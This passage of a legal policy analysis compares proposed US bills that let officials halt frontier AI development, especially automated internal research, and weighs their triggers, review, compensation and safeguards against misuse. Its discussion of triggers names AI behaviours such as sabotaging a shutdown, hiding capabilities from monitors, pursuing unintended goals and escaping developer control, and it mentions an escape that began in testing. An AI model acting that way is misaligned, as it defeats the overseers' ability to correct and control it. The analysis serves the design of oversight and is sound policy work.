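| Who is covered | Companies offering others a system that took over $100 million of compute to develop, and earning at least $500 million a year from it | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of advanced AI systems, from the start of training | Anyone developing superintelligence or the most advanced AI |
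| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | None; the duties are continuous | None; the ban and pause are in the law itself |
| What officials may order | Stop running a model, cut off users, or shut it down | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | Hand over code, training data and weights | Remove dangerous capabilities; destroy superintelligence |
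| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Programme ends after seven years | Ban is permanent; pause lasts until federal rules exist |
| Review | Petition to the department within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Department hearing, then the federal district court in Washington | No special procedure | None in the announcement |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
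| Status | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Sent to committee 29 September 2025 | Published 23 September 2026 |

In March, Sanders had also introduced S. 4214 in the U.S. Senate (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. It would not affect research that a developer runs on chips it already has. None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will have to be reintroduced.

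### Which bills would cover automated research inside a company

The hypothetical developer would probably be a covered company under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). To be covered, a company must offer its technology to others, and the developer sells its older models, though not its newest one. The newest model would be a covered technology on cost alone. If that model caused an incident, officials could argue that they may give the company orders about any of its covered technology. The developer would answer that the definitions refer throughout to one technology, the one it sells. The department could settle much of this by rule, since the bill would require it to update both definitions every year.

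A bigger obstacle is that an incident must already have happened. Incidents include sabotaging a shutdown, hiding a capability from monitors, and pursuing a goal the developer did not intend. The last could cover fairly minor misbehaviour, because it requires no damage. However, fast research by an obedient system would not count. The bill also excludes anything in structured testing, so it might not clearly cover an escape that began as a test, as OpenAI's did.

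The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the only one that mentions "automated AI development capabilities", which the Energy Department would have to analyse in a report to Congress. The department could demand a developer's weights and code before release, which would help with disclosure. But the bill prohibits only deployment outside the company, so a developer that took part in the testing could keep using its model for research. Officials would also have to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", but Congress would need to pass another law to carry any of them out.

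The Sanders–Casar bill would cover internal research most fully, because it would pause advanced AI development wherever in a company it took place. The pause would begin immediately rather than after a warning, so the bill is not a standby statute. The FRONTIER Act is the closest fit for a government that wants to act only after evidence of automated research.

### What "imminent catastrophic risk" means

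The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk by the size and the cause of the harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident a frontier model must do one of three things:

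- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Automated research is not on the list, so the commerce secretary could not lawfully order a halt if evaluators found only that AI systems did 80 per cent of the developer's research. But the bill requires that the developer's use of "a frontier model" contribute to an incident involving "a frontier model", and it does not say that the two must be the same model. The secretary could therefore argue that using today's model to build its successor creates a risk that the successor will escape. To support that argument, the secretary would need evidence about how well the company controls its models, as well as how fast it improves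 them.

The word "imminent" may restrict officials less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is already a chance of future harm, so read literally, the definition requires only that the chance exist now, even if the harm is a year away. A court might well reject that reading, because almost any model with strong hacking skills would then qualify and "imminent" would add very little.

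The compute threshold is another problem, because the department could raise it from 10^26 operations but could not lower it. If automated research produced equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, some of the most dangerous models might fall below the threshold.

### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Officials would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but they could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it any number of times, making a new finding for each renewal.

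The order could restrict particular uses, forbidding the developer to use its newest model for AI research while allowing it to run safety tests or serve customers. Officials could do this much less confidently under the DPA. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped it disobey, which might include a cloud company. It would normally extend to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. A successor that had merely benefited from better training code might not be covered, though the restricted model could no longer lawfully write that code.

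Under the bill, no court could hear a developer's ordinary challenge to a provisional order until a final order replaced it, which might take 45 days. Anthropic got its California injunction in 17 days. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency section or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether the exception covers a claim that officials issued a particular order to punish a critic, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won in California.

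In return, the bill would protect developers from improvised orders. Neither the president nor any agency could use another law to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law specifically referred to this section. Officials might avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as the danger of foreign theft or the speed of the research alone, which is not a catastrophic risk under the bill. If they cited speed, a judge would ask why Congress had left it out when writing a power to halt internal research. Under Justice Jackson's test in *Youngstown*, the president might then be acting against Congress's will.

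### Who decides, and on what evidence

The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the commerce secretary, who must consult an under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods for making one, so a secretary could avoid the requirement by never publishing any. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing them.

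Lieu's bill gives the decision to the homeland security secretary, who would act through the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The cybersecurity agency knows more about attacks on computer networks than about AI research. The Commerce Department has an AI testing centre but also promotes American industry, so it might hesitate to stop a leading company.

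Independent evaluators could make either choice safer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must hire a licensed verifier, who has 72 hours to tell the secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could require a verifier's finding of such a risk for any order lasting more than two weeks. The verifier would depend on the developer for its fees and on the department for its licence, so both might put pressure on it. A panel whose members and budget came from elsewhere would be more reliable.

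The law would also need a better trigger for research automation. Congress could require findings that AI systems do most of the developer's research and that its staff cannot reliably detect and stop sabotage by those systems. Speed alone would be a poor trigger, because a company might progress quickly and still supervise its systems well. Evaluators could test the staff's ability to catch sabotage by planting faulty changes in the research code and seeing whether anyone noticed. The developer would then know what it had to improve to get the order lifted.

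### How long an order lasts, and who reviews it

Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary could keep research halted indefinitely by renewing the order about four times a year. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date. By comparison, Britain's emergency regulations expire after 30 days.

Congress could instead make every order expire after 60 days unless it passed a law extending the order. This would reverse the default under the National Emergencies Act, where an emergency continues unless Congress has the votes to end it. It would also be consistent with *Chadha*, because an extension would go to the president for signature like any other bill. But even a justified halt would end if Congress deadlocked.

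Courts could review an emergency order sooner than the FRONTIER Act allows, while still letting it take effect immediately. The order could stay in force while a designated court held a hearing for the developer within seven days. The judge and lawyers with security clearance could see the classified evidence. The court could then check that officials had some real evidence, and leave a full review for later. An order to delete a model should have to wait for the hearing unless the delay would be dangerous.

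### Paying for a halt

Neither bill that allows a shutdown order provides for compensation, and under *Central Eureka* the Constitution probably would not require any for a temporary halt. Congress could still choose to pay. If a 45-day order left 100,000 chips idle, their rental value at $2.74 an hour each would be about $296 million. That is a modest sum for a government facing a catastrophe, and a company that expected payment would have less reason to hide evidence or resist the order.

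But the developer could still use most of the chips to serve customers. Paying the full amount would also reward a company for neglecting its safeguards. A sensible compromise would compensate a developer only if a court later found the order unlawful, or if officials kept it in force after the developer had fixed the problem. Officials would then have a financial reason to be careful about the evidence.

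### Equal treatment and political misuse

Halting only one developer would help its rivals, including any whose research was just as dangerous. But requiring officials to halt everyone or no one would punish companies with good safeguards. Congress could require officials to examine every comparable developer within 30 days of the first order and explain in writing why they had treated any of them differently. A company that suspected retaliation could use those explanations in court.

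In June 2026, days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei proposed that the government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if a third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in the use of this power, as Rozenshtein noted. His proposal covered only deployment, so it would not have stopped research on an unreleased model. His call in November for speed limits came closer to doing so.

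The FRONTIER Act usefully requires officials to give written reasons, tell Congress within three days of issuing an order, and publish final orders with any necessary redactions. They need not publish provisional orders, so the public might not hear of a halt for weeks. Congress could require at least a short notice naming the company and the type of restriction. It could also state plainly that a developer may bring a retaliation claim from the first day.

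An expiry date would make Congress review the whole law. The testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill ends after seven years, but the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. Three years might suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. Congress should also let any order in force run to its own end date even if the law expires first, since it let the DPA lapse for several weeks in 2025 and could do the same with this law.

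These protections all guard against officials who act too readily. An administration that opposed any halt could ignore a warning, because both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act provide only that the secretary "may" issue an order. Congress could require a short halt to begin automatically 72 hours after an independent panel made the required findings, unless the secretary rejected them in writing. The secretary could still reject every finding, but would have to send Congress the reasons and the panel's evidence.
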